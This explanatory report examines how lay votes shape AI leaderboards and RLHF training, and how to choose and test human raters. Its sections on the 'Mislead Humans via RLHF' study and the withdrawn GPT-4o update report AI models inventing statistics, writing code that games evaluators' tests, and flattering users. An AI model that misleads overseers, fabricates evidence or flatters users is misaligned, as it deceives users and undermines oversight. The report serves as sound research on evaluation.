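A ranking based on lay votes puts the AI systems that lay raters like best at the top, whether or not experts would agree. A system trained on the same votes learns to produce more of what those raters liked. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too eager to please, and user ratings had probably contributed. Other researchers later found serious faults in the setup of the best-known experiment on this danger, so it is weaker evidence than it first seemed.

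### From votes to a leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, a website later renamed LMArena and then Arena, shows visitors two answers to their prompt from unnamed models and asks which is better. The site turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each competitor a rating, R, and predicts each contest from the difference between two ratings. On the Elo scale, familiar from chess, the formula is:

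P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((RB - RA)/400))

Two models with equal ratings each win half the time. A model with a 100-point lead wins 64% of the time, and one with a 200-point lead wins 76%. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, the formula predicts that A will beat C 76% of the time, even if nobody has compared A and C. The site can therefore rank hundreds of models without testing every pair.

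LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the group that then ran the site, explains how to calculate the ratings with a logistic regression. For each vote, a program computes a penalty equal to the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the current ratings gave the winner. The penalty is 0.45 if that probability was 64% and 1.02 if it was 36%. The program chooses the ratings with the lowest average penalty. These ratings summarise how people voted, and the calculation uses no other measure of quality.

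The formula also works in reverse, turning a win rate P into a rating lead of 400 × log10(P / (1 - P)). In the prose study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, general readers chose prompted AI text over human text 57% of the time and experts chose it 27% of the time. Treating the two kinds of text as competitors gives these leads:

| Voters | Share choosing AI text | Odds of choosing AI text | AI text's rating lead |
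|---|---|---|---|
| General readers | 57% | 1.349 | +52 |
| Experts | 27% | 0.361 | -177 |

The leads come from the unrounded shares, 57.4% and 26.5%. The rounded percentages would give +49 and -173.

The same AI text is 52 points ahead of the human text on the lay raters' board and 177 points behind on the experts' board. If both groups voted on one board, the order would depend on each group's share of the votes. Experts would have to cast about 24% of the votes for the two texts to tie, and a public website is unlikely to attract that many trained writers.

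### From votes to a training target

Developers also use votes to train models, in a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Asking people to judge every answer during training would be too slow, so developers first train a reward model, a program that predicts people's votes. It gives each answer a score, r, and a common version uses the Bradley-Terry formula with answers as the competitors:

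P(voter prefers answer 1 to answer 2) = 1 / (1 + e^(r2 - r1))

A leaderboard rates only the models that people have voted on, but a reward model has to score answers that nobody has seen, so it learns which features of a text tend to win votes. If raters favour long or confident answers, the reward model will usually give such answers higher scores.

The developers then have the language model write answers, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. They usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In theory, the best model under this penalty multiplies the original model's odds of one answer over another by e^(g/b), where g is the first answer's reward minus the second's and b is the strength of the penalty.

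A slight preference among voters can therefore have a large effect on the trained model. Suppose a model writes in two styles equally often, and 57.4% of voters prefer the first. A reward model that learned this preference exactly would score the first style 0.30 higher. With b set at 0.1, training would multiply the odds of that style by e^3, or about 20, so the model would use it about 95% of the time. Real training may not shift the model that far, but it pushes in the same direction. If experts disliked the style, training on the lay preference would make the model worse by their standard.

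#### Random errors and consistent preferences

Random mistakes in the votes do less harm. Suppose experts prefer human text 73% of the time, but a faulty website randomly reverses 30% of their votes. The recorded share would fall to about 59% (0.73 × 0.7 + 0.27 × 0.3). The reward model would underestimate how much experts preferred human text, but it would still give human text the higher score. With 100 votes, the margin of error on that 59% is about 10 percentage points, too wide to rule out an even split. With 10,000 votes it is about 1 point, so the preference for human text is clear.

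More votes from general readers would bring the estimate closer to their own 57%, not to the experts' 27%. LMArena's confidence intervals have the same limit, because they cover chance variation in the votes but not differences between groups of voters. Taking a majority vote on each pair doesn't correct for those differences either.

Lay raters seem to disagree a lot about prose but share a slight preference for AI text. A reward model trained on enough of their votes would average out the disagreements and learn the slight preference.

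### Did human feedback make wrong answers more convincing?

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human feedback makes errors harder to spot. In one task, a small language model read a story of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote short programs. Both tasks have correct answers, which the researchers could compare with people's judgements.

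They trained the story model in two ways, once with a reward model trained on people's judgements of arguments about such stories and once with a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For programs, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. This imitated people in a pilot study, who typically wrote two or three easy tests.

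The researchers then recruited 35 people to judge the story answers and ten computer science or electronic engineering students to judge the programs. Evaluators had three minutes for each story answer and ten minutes for each program. The researchers sampled 250 questions per task and paid evaluators more for correct judgements. The evaluators didn't know whether an answer came from before or after training.

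| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose although the models hardly became more accurate. The last two columns include only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase can't come from easier questions. The evaluators also put in at least as much effort after training as before.

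The trained story model gave more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. In one answer about academic publishing, it made up statistics, and an evaluator cited them as a reason for agreeing. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. One such program passed 26.8% of the official tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% but usually failed the first test an evaluator wrote.

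These evaluators weren't typical lay raters. The programmers knew Python, and most of the story readers described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. Their results are evidence that limited time can produce errors even when people have relevant skills, but they don't show whether less skilled raters would do worse.

#### What the later re-analysis found

Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll examined the experiment's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026). They found that the software had cut each story to about 482 tokens before the model received it. Using GPT-4o as a judge, they estimated that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models were never given the stories, so they could reward an argument for sounding plausible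 but couldn't check it against the text.

The story model had little chance of learning to answer correctly under these conditions. When the critics repeated its training with Arena votes, it learned to choose the same letter, A or B, for about 98% of questions. They then switched to a newer model, had it reason step by step before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the full stories. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, while accuracy in the original experiment had stayed close to 50%.

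In a further test, the critics kept the newer model but went back to cutting its stories short and hiding them from the reward model. Accuracy then barely rose above guessing, but it didn't fall as it had in their copy of the original experiment. The full stories therefore explain most of the gain in accuracy, but the choice of model or the step-by-step reasoning may also affect whether training does harm. The critics reran only the experiment with Arena votes, although they also found shortened prompts in about a third of the programming problems.

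Wen and colleagues defended their design in a reply included in the critics' LessWrong post, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argued that many developers have to shorten long texts, and that withholding the story from the reward model simulates people who have no time to check a long document. The second point is reasonable if the aim is to study raters who can't verify an answer. But the original paper described its methods as standard practice and didn't mention either limitation.

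The critics didn't repeat the human evaluations, so nobody has shown that the original evaluators judged the answers more accurately than reported. Those evaluators did approve more wrong answers after the model was trained, but the re-analysis undermines the claim that ordinary training on human feedback would have the same effect. When the reward reflects correct answers and the model can work them out, training may reward accuracy more than persuasion.

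### Crowd workers and imitation models

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) raised the same concern earlier, though its models were not trained on votes. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained small open models to copy ChatGPT's answers. About 70 crowd workers then compared the copies with ChatGPT on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated roughly 70% of the best copy's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

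Training on a broad collection of ChatGPT answers, however, did not make the models more accurate on standard tests of factual knowledge, programming and general problem-solving, and sometimes made them less accurate. Adding more of the same data also did little to raise the crowd's ratings, whereas starting with a larger model improved both ratings and test scores.

Gudibande and colleagues attribute the contrast to style. In one example, a copy's explanation of a machine-learning method was completely wrong, but it was laid out like ChatGPT's, as a tidy list with an introduction and a summary. A crowd worker who didn't know the subject could easily miss the errors.

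The ratings and the tests used different questions, though, so the crowd may have judged many of the 255 answers correctly. The copies did follow instructions better than the models they started from. The 70% figure also includes ties, so it suggests that raters missed differences in accuracy but doesn't establish that they preferred the less accurate answers.

Training on narrower data also worked better. When the researchers trained a copy only on ChatGPT's answers to factual questions like those in one of the tests, its accuracy on that test improved greatly and approached ChatGPT's. Imitation could therefore teach specific skills, but the crowd's ratings did not reliably show which skills a model had learned. Three years later, in July 2026, Arena acknowledged that its own voters also find factual accuracy hard to judge, since checking claims is slow, and introduced a separate ranking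 that takes accuracy into account.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

The clearest example from a widely used product is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI calls this sycophancy and considers it a safety concern, partly because people ask ChatGPT for personal advice.

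User ratings affected the update at two stages. The first was training, when OpenAI added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy under control. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, so the new reward probably made the problem worse.

Later, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions of a product. Those users seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none explicitly identified sycophancy, and OpenAI had no specific test for it. The company released the update on the strength of the favourable results, despite the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

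OpenAI's account doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs-up data. The update combined several changes, including new ways of using memory and recent information, and each had seemed beneficial on its own. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and gives no figures for the A/B test. The account therefore supports the conclusion that user approval contributed to a bad release, but not that training on user ratings was the only cause.

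It is also uncertain how many users would have preferred the update after longer use. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. A user may enjoy being told that quitting their job is brave, then regret quitting a month later. Their thumbs-up would accurately record their first reaction but be a poor measure of whether the advice served them well.

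### Training for the leaderboard

Developers can also aim for a high rank on a public leaderboard. In April 2025, the version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta entered on LMArena differed from the one it released. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the entered version was customised "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena added the released version to the site and changed its rules.

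Developers can also select for voters' preferences without a reward model. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the site's policy as of April 2026, lets companies test several unreleased versions of a model under anonymous labels, see the results privately, and release the version voters liked best. Each test collects at least 1,000 votes. At 1,000 votes, the standard error is about 11 rating points for a model evenly matched with its opponents. If ten versions were equally good, the top scorer would appear about 17 points better than average by chance.

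Arena treats a score from anonymous testing as preliminary until enough new votes come in after the release. This should remove most of the advantage from luck. But if voters consistently prefer a flattering version, it will keep its lead in the new votes.

In October 2026, Arena reported that the image model FLUX.2-dev had risen to second place on the site's text-to-image leaderboard after training on five million Arena votes, combined with rewards for meeting written criteria. This suggests that such training can make a model more popular with the same kind of voters. The ranking doesn't show whether illustrators or photographers would also think the images had improved.

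### Adjusting votes for style

Arena's main defence against superficial preferences is to estimate how much style affects the votes and remove that effect from the ratings. LMSYS introduced this method in 2024 by adding the length of the two answers and their numbers of headings, lists and bold passages to the regression that produces the ratings. Each feature gets its own coefficient, so a model that wins partly by writing long answers no longer gets full credit for those wins.

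LMSYS divides each difference by the two answers' total, then normalises the result. A difference of 20 tokens therefore counts for little between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, where it is about 2% of the total, but for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens, where it is a third.

Length mattered most, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. These coefficients are probably per standard deviation. If so, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally strong rival's would win about 56% of the time. That advantage equals about 43 rating points, and several models moved a long way when LMSYS adjusted for length.

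| Model | Rank from votes alone | Rank adjusted for style |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |

These models are now old, but the site still adjusts for style and has also introduced a control for emotional tone. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival leaderboard that adjusts for length, formatting and how long an answer takes to load.

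Controlling for length and formatting can remove credit for real merit along with superficial appeal. LMSYS gives the example of an answer that sets out its reasoning, which makes it both longer and better. Votes alone can't show how much of the answer's success comes from its length and how much from its quality, so LMSYS proposed randomised trials to find out. These controls also don't correct for a false claim in a short, plain answer.

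#### Other corrections by late 2026

Arena has found further biases, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, which runs to 26 October 2026. In March 2026, the site began turning a tenth of ordinary chats into comparisons between two models. Voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. Arena now includes both effects in the regression. It also removes votes from people whose voting patterns look arbitrary.

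Since July 2026, visitors to Arena's text and search boards have been able to choose a ranking that combines votes with factual accuracy. *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (Arena, 2026) defines a factual claim as one that credible online sources confirm. The option is off by default and is inside a menu of corrections. Because it adds information that the votes lack, it deals more directly than the style adjustment with errors that raters can't see.

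In June 2026, Arena also launched Agent Arena, which ranks models on longer tasks by counting events such as users downloading a file or expressing disapproval. Some of these signals still depend on lay satisfaction, but a user who has tried to run a program knows more about its faults than one who has only looked at it.

### Do expert votes give a different ranking?

In November 2025, LMArena launched a separate Expert board, which counts only votes on the 5.5% of prompts that require the most specific knowledge and deepest reasoning. The site describes the people who write these prompts as expert users, but the changelog mentions no check of their qualifications, so a student who pastes in a difficult exam question could count as an expert voter.

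Some models rank quite differently on LMArena's Expert board than on its general board. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compares 139 models using data from 1 December 2025, after adjusting for style. Two models with almost equal ratings on the general board were far apart on the Expert board.

| Model | General rating | Expert rating |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1460 | 1545 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1465 | 1440 |

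By the Elo formula, Opus would beat Grok about 49% of the time on general prompts and about 65% of the time on expert ones. Grok's five-point lead on the general board is almost a tie, so that board comes closer to missing the difference between the two models than to reversing it. Versions of GPT-4o were rated 29 to 39 points lower on the Expert board, while models that reason at length before answering typically gained about 15 points.

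These differences could come from the questions rather than the voters. A model that reasons well may have a large advantage on a hard proof but none on a birthday message. To find out whether experts judge differently, Arena would need experts and other users to vote on the same pairs of answers. The December 2025 data also predates the models that lead in late 2026, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so it can't show whether expert and general rankings still differ for them.

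### What user votes do measure

A defender of these boards can reply that votes measure what users like. Visitors to Arena write their own prompts, so they often know better than an outside expert what they wanted. LMSYS similarly argues that people care about a response's style as well as its content.

This reply is weaker when the user also wants a correct answer and can't tell whether they got one, as with the warfarin question. Even for matters of taste, a leaderboard shows the average preference of the people who chose to vote, and individual users may want something quite different.

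User ratings can also reveal faults that experts overlook. OpenAI still considers thumbs-down ratings useful, because they usually mean that something went wrong. But votes are direct evidence only of which answer users prefer, not of which is more accurate. A developer who wants answers that are both preferred and accurate needs to check accuracy separately before using the votes to choose or train a model.

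## Can more raters, training or better rubrics correct the ranking?

More raters can't correct an inverted ranking, because they make the majority more likely to choose the weaker work. Training and clearer rubrics have helped in some trials but not in others. For short stories, the best-supported remedy is to choose raters with some experience in the field, even if they aren't recognised experts.

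### More raters

Suppose each rater independently has a 40% chance of picking the better of two works. With 11 raters, the chance that a majority, at least six, picks the better work is about 25%.

| Number of raters | Majority is right, if each rater is right 40% of the time | Majority is right, if each rater is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% |
| 11 | 25% | 75% |
| 101 | 2% | 98% |

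A much weaker bias has the same effect in a large enough crowd. If each rater is right 48% of the time, a majority of 1,001 raters is right about 10% of the time.

Real raters do better on some pairs than on others. If most people would prefer the better work in 70 pairs out of 100, a very large crowd will get those 70 right and the other 30 wrong. Hiring more raters removes chance errors but doesn't correct the ranking of those 30 pairs.

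The comparison of students with poetry experts mentioned earlier shows this limit in real ratings. In *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique* (Kaufman, Baer and colleagues, 2008), ten published poets and 106 college students rated the creativity of 205 very short science-fiction poems. Other students had written each poem in about ten minutes.

| | Poets | Students |
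|---|---|---|
| Number of raters | 10 | 106 |
| Reliability of the whole group | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Reliability adjusted to ten raters | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Average score | 3.09 | 4.47 |

The two groups' average ratings correlated at only 0.22. Two of the paper's figures look wrong. Adjusting the reliability of a ten-poet panel to ten raters shouldn't change it, and the highest student average for a poem was 6.88 on a scale that stopped at 6. Using a different scale for the students' scores wouldn't affect the correlation, but another kind of data error could have changed it.

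Dividing a correlation by the square root of a group's reliability estimates what the correlation would be if the group were unlimited in size. For the students, this gives 0.216 / √0.935, or about 0.22, so going from 106 students to a million would barely raise their correlation with the poets.

More raters helped with short stories. In *Furious Activity vs. Understanding*, Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2013) drew 100 random groups of ten from 106 students who had rated 205 stories, and compared each group's ratings with those of ten professional writers.

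| Students compared with the experts | Correlation for poems | Correlation for stories |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.17 (estimate) | 0.56 (average) |
| 106 | 0.22 | 0.72 |
| Unlimited | 0.22 (estimate) | 0.75 (estimate) |

The students agreed with the experts much more about stories than about poems. Averaging more students' ratings made the agreement on stories clearer, but it couldn't do the same for poems, because the two groups agreed so little about them.

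### Removing raters who disagree

Researchers sometimes drop raters who often disagree with the majority, on the assumption that they are careless. This works if the majority is usually right, but it can remove the most accurate raters if the majority is usually wrong.

Suppose 101 people judge many pairs of translations. Thirty of them know both languages and pick the better version 80% of the time. The other 71 prefer smooth wording and pick the better version only 30% of the time. The majority is then right on about 12% of the pairs. Those who know both languages agree with the majority on about 29% of the pairs, and the others agree with it on about 67%. A rule that drops anyone who agrees with the majority less than half the time would therefore remove the people who know both languages. The majority of the remaining 71 would be right on fewer than one in a thousand pairs.

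The filtered data would also look better, because the remaining raters agree more with each other. Giving less weight to raters who disagree, instead of dropping them, causes a milder version of the same problem.

Attention checks are safer if they test only whether someone has read the text, but raters in the 2015 poetry study still ranked weaker poems above stronger ones despite such checks. Researchers can also select raters by their accuracy on pairs whose order is already known, which doesn't depend on the majority's opinion.

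Selecting raters by their personal traits is less certain to work. *Assessing Raters* (2021) reports that novices judged creativity with more discernment if they were creative themselves, open to experience, motivated and willing to take their time. But in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had 165 crowd workers classify political texts and found that neither political knowledge nor time spent predicted how well the workers agreed with trained coders, after controlling for differences between the tasks. The results may differ because the coding tasks had little to do with creativity.

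### The "surprisingly popular" answer

Another approach keeps everyone's votes but looks for signs that a minority knows something the majority doesn't. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes asking each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will vote. The method then chooses the answer that gets more votes than people predicted, even if it loses the vote.

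Their main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because Philadelphia is large and famous. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but expect to be outvoted. Both groups therefore predict a large majority for yes. The actual majority is smaller, which makes "no", the correct answer, surprisingly popular.

Asking people how confident they are isn't enough to find the right answer. Prelec and colleagues prove this with an idealised model in which the Philadelphia question and a similar one, whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, produce the same votes and confidence but different predictions. The average predictions in the table follow from their figures.

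| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Voters who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say no | 83% | 83% |
| Yes votes predicted by those who say yes | 86% | 50% |
| Yes votes predicted by those who say no | 71% | 25% |
| Average prediction of yes votes | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No (correct) | Yes (correct) |

Across 490 real questions, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The largest reduction was 48%, on questions about state capitals. The reduction was only 14% on general knowledge questions put to workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. These workers usually predicted that answers would split fairly evenly, which gave the method little chance to overturn the majority.

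In the test closest to judging creative work, art professionals and lay people guessed the market prices of 90 twentieth-century artworks. Both groups guessed too low. For a $100,000 work, the average professional had a 30% chance of saying it cost more than $30,000, but a majority of the professionals said so only 10% of the time. Prelec and colleagues explain that each person reasonably assumes expensive art is rare, and a vote counts this shared assumption once for every voter. Their method in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a "high" verdict from 50% to about 25%.

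However, a price is a fact that researchers can look up. The method also needs a minority of raters who know something relevant. It could help with a mistranslated notice if a few raters know the original language and expect the others to miss the mistake. If no rater can spot the mistake, there is no correct minority view for the method to recover.

On matters of taste, an answer may be surprisingly popular without being better. Suppose people expect 10% of readers to prefer an unrhymed poem and 30% do. The method would choose the unrhymed poem, but this may show only that people underestimated how many readers like such poems.

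### Raters with some experience

Partial expertise seems to bring raters' judgments closer to those of experts. In the film study described earlier, IMDb users' ratings correlated more strongly with professional critics' ratings (0.72) than college students' ratings did (0.43), though the IMDb users may simply have picked up the critics' tastes.

The story study in *Furious Activity vs. Understanding* is a better test because the researchers recruited the raters and gave them all the same stories. The 41 "quasi-experts" were students researching creativity, trainee primary teachers, and trainee and working English teachers. Their combined ratings correlated at 0.89 with those of the professional writers, compared with 0.72 for the 106 novices.

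Small groups of quasi-experts were also reliable. The four groups, with 9 to 12 members each, had reliabilities of 0.86 to 0.92, while random groups of ten novices averaged 0.53. A researcher could therefore replace 100 students with about ten English teachers and probably get closer to the experts' ranking. Motivation may explain some of the gap, since the quasi-experts were paid a small amount and the novices took part for course credit.

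For poetry, *Furious Activity vs. Understanding* cites a study of gifted high-school students with a strong interest in writing, which reports a correlation of 0.78. The correlation for ordinary college students was only 0.22, but the two groups rated different poems, which may explain some of the difference.

Partial expertise isn't enough in every field. The same paper reports mixed results when engineering quasi-experts rated mousetrap designs. It also describes a study by Hekkert and van Wieringen in which experts, quasi-experts and novices tended to agree about figurative paintings. Experts and novices differed widely in how much they liked abstract paintings, with quasi-experts in between. Raters may therefore need more experience when a work's merits are harder to see.

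### Training novices

Training has brought novices' judgments closer to those of experts in at least one controlled trial. Pacific Standard's *Can You Learn to Judge Creativity?* describes the experiment, apparently the one by Storme and colleagues (2014). The training group had a short lesson on the components of creativity, rated some children's paintings from 1 to 7, and then learned how a panel of experts had rated the same paintings. A control group did an unrelated task with the paintings.

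The trained group's later ratings were closer to the experts'. When its members rated the same paintings again four weeks later, they were also more consistent than the control group. The untrained judges agreed with each other as much as the experts did, so they seem to have shared a different standard. Most participants were young women at university, which might partly explain why they agreed.

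Feedback of this kind teaches people to predict a panel's scores. They may learn to notice qualities they had missed, or only what the panel likes. To find out which, researchers could ask trained novices to judge new works that a different panel of experts had rated. If the novices had learned only the first panel's preferences, they should agree less with the second panel than with the first.

Showing raters examples may be enough for some tasks. In Dollinger and Shafran (2005), *Note on Consensual Assessment Technique in Creativity Research*, five psychologists looked at 16 drawings that showed the range of work in an earlier study, then rated new drawings by 200 students. Their average ratings correlated at 0.91 with those of five artists. But no psychologists rated the drawings without first seeing the examples, so the two groups might have agreed anyway.

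A later trial, *Training Idea Evaluation*, found no benefit from training. Participants chose the most effective solution to a problem from a list. One group received brief instructions on what quality and originality mean, another also received examples and feedback, and a control group received no training. The groups' choices didn't differ significantly. The training came after a single task, so a longer course might have worked better.

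But long training doesn't guarantee agreement. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026) taught 24 linguistics students for a semester to recognise evaluative language, such as praise or moral judgement, in transcripts of TED talks. Two students then classified every sentence of each talk, and an experienced linguist classified a sample.

The students often disagreed with each other, especially about talks on history and psychology. They agreed unusually well on entertainment talks, but agreement on those talks was among the lowest once the linguist's labels were included. Training may therefore leave people with a shared misunderstanding, though one pair of students could have made similar decisions by chance. None of the students was a native English speaker, and there was no untrained group, so we can't tell from this study whether the course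 helped.

### Clearer rubrics

A better rubric can make lay raters agree with each other without making them agree with experts. Nakamura and colleagues tested this by asking crowd workers whether each of 20 political texts was about an adversary's domestic politics. Ten workers used a short set of rules, and another 12 used a revised set with clearer definitions, examples and guidance for mixed cases.

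With the revised rules, the chance that two randomly chosen workers would classify a text differently fell from about 42% to 29%, a significant improvement (p = 0.005). Their agreement with the three trained coders rose only from 60% to 66%, which wasn't significant (p = 0.167). The true change in this agreement could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of 6 percentage points to a rise of 17. The revised rules may have improved it, but 20 texts are too few to tell.

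The trained coders agreed with each other much more under the revised rules. Their Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, rose from about 0.27 to 0.64 on 100 texts. But the coders were Nakamura, Tan and Yean, who had written the revised rules and may have understood them better than an outsider would. They had also seen the texts before.

Rubrics that other experts wrote provide a fairer test. The same three coders used the original instructions from two earlier studies, and their alphas (0.51 and 0.55) were close to the original coders' (0.45 and 0.56). Careful people can therefore apply someone else's rules as consistently as the original team did, at least when sorting texts into categories.

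Rules for scoring quality are harder to write. The 2015 crowd workers had separate statements for skill, imagination and other qualities, yet they scored beginners' poems higher on most of these qualities. The statements didn't explain how to recognise skill in an unrhymed poem. A rubric with annotated examples might do better, but the codebook experiment can't show whether such a rubric would reverse a preference.

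### Marking errors and adding notes

Asking raters to mark specific errors can stop them from relying on an overall impression, but only if they can spot the errors. Professional translators who marked each mistake ranked human translations first. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, crowd workers also looked for specific errors, but they missed more factual errors when the writing sounded assertive. Those workers also needed a way to check the facts.

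These studies didn't have the same lay raters judge the same texts with and without error marking, so they can't show how much error marking helps. A researcher could test this with three groups of lay raters, one working without error marking, one with it, and one with error marking plus the source text or a list of relevant facts. If only the third group did better, the raters had lacked information rather than a good scoring method.

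There is even less direct evidence that explanatory notes help. The children's poems in the 2015 study suggest that easier texts can remove an inversion, but these were different poems rather than difficult poems with notes added. *Furious Activity vs. Understanding* cites a study by Silvia in which people with some art training understood complex pictures better than novices and found them more interesting. Notes might have a similar effect, but people who seek out art training may already enjoy complex pictures.

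### Expert raters and their limits

Experts cost more per person, but researchers need fewer of them. The Spearman-Brown formula, applied to the reliabilities that Kaufman and colleagues report for the science-fiction poems, implies that five or six poets would reach the usual standard of 0.70. About 18 students would reach the same reliability, but their ranking would still be very different from the poets'.

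Since celebrated poets may be a poor choice for judging beginners, Kaufman and colleagues suggest creative writing teachers, who often read such work.

Experts add little if careful non-experts would reach the same answer. Nakamura and colleagues asked five political scientists who specialised in climate security or fiscal policy to classify 20 texts on their subject. Thirteen language models had mostly agreed on half of the texts and disagreed on the other half. The trained coders weren't specialists in either subject. The table shows how often two people gave a text the same label.

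| People compared | Clear texts | Contested texts |
|---|---|---|
| Two specialists | 93% | 60% |
| A specialist and a trained non-specialist | 90% | 56% |
| A specialist and a crowd worker | 68% | 66% |

On clear texts, the trained non-specialists agreed with the specialists almost as well as the specialists agreed with each other. The crowd workers did much worse, although they used the same rules. The non-specialists were doctoral students in political science, so the comparison shows how well careful people with related training can do, but not how well an attentive member of the public would do.

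On contested texts, the specialists agreed with each other only 60% of the time, while random guessing between two labels would give about 50% agreement. Hiring a specialist wouldn't settle these cases, because a second specialist might well give the other label. The crowd workers' 66% comes from only 20 contested texts, and they agreed with the specialists about as often on the clear ones, so it isn't a sign of greater skill.

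Researchers should therefore have several experts judge some of the works independently before treating the experts' order as correct. Where the experts split evenly, recording a tie would be more honest than counting lay raters as wrong for choosing either work.

### Choosing and testing raters

#### Choose the audience

The first step is to decide who will use the output and what they need from it. A greetings-card company needs to know which verse its customers like, so a sample of those customers should judge the verses. A clinic that sends advice to patients needs to know whether patients understand the advice and whether it is safe. General crowd workers may not represent those customers or patients well.

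#### Divide the criteria

Lay raters should judge the qualities for which their own reactions are the best evidence, and experts should judge those that require knowledge of the field to assess.

| Output | Questions for lay raters | Questions for experts |
|---|---|---|
| Translated notice | Is it clear and polite? | Does it match the original? |
| Medical answer | Do you understand it, and would you follow it? | Is it accurate and safe? |
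| Poem for a magazine | Did you enjoy it? | Is it skilful, and has it been done before? |

It is unclear how well lay raters can judge originality. Kaufman and colleagues describe a study of student art, also by Hekkert and van Wieringen, in which experts and interested non-experts gave related scores for originality but unrelated ones for craftsmanship and quality. The 2015 workers ranked the poems in the expected order only for Novelty. Lay raters may be able to tell that a work is unusual, but they need to know the field to tell whether it is new.

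It would be better to reject any answer that fails the experts' safety check, then let lay raters choose among the rest, than to simply average the two sets of scores. With equal weights on a ten-point scale, averaging would rank a dangerous medical answer that scores 10 for warmth and 2 for safety above a safe one that scores 4 for warmth and 7 for safety.

#### Pilot on pairs of known order

Before collecting thousands of ratings, researchers should test the raters on about 30 pairs where several experts, judging blind, agree which work is better. The raters should see the pairs in random order and without names. Their majority choice on each pair counts as one result.

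If the raters were only guessing, they would pick the better work in about 15 of the 30 pairs. The chance that they would pick it in 10 or fewer is about 5%, so a score of 10 or lower is a warning sign of inversion. By the same calculation, a score of 20 or more is fairly good evidence that they tend to choose the better work. A score in between is weak evidence either way. The calculation needs 30 different pairs, because 30 votes on one pair would show only what people think of those two works.

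A pilot of this size can easily miss an inversion. If the majority would choose the better work in only 40% of all such pairs, it would still choose the better work in more than 10 of the pilot's pairs about 71% of the time, and the inversion would go undetected. With 100 pairs, the equivalent warning level is 41 or fewer, which would detect the same bias about 62% of the time. Researchers who test many criteria should also expect an occasional false alarm.

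The choice of pairs matters as much as the number. If the better work is easier to read in every pair, raters who care only about ease will get a perfect score. The better work should therefore be harder to read in half the pairs, and researchers should analyze the two halves separately. Suppose a crowd picks the better work in 14 of the 15 pairs where it is easier to read, but in only 4 of the 15 where it is harder. Its total of 18 out of 30 is slightly better than chance, even though it preferred the weaker work in 11 of the 15 harder pairs.

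Reversing the scores of raters who rank weaker work above stronger work would correct the ranking only if the same bias applied to every work. Reversing the 2015 workers' Quality scores would have put the professional poems for adults first, but it would also have put the amateur children's poems ahead of the professional ones. A safer response is to change the raters, the instructions or the information they receive, then run the pilot again with new pairs.

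## Can language models replace lay raters?

Language models have ranked the 2015 poems much closer to the reference ranking than lay raters did, but they aren't yet a safe replacement. The models may have recognised some of the poems, and the same two models later gave opposite verdicts on poems by AI. A language model used as a judge therefore needs checking against experts, especially where lay raters are known to go wrong.

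### How the models judged the 90 poems

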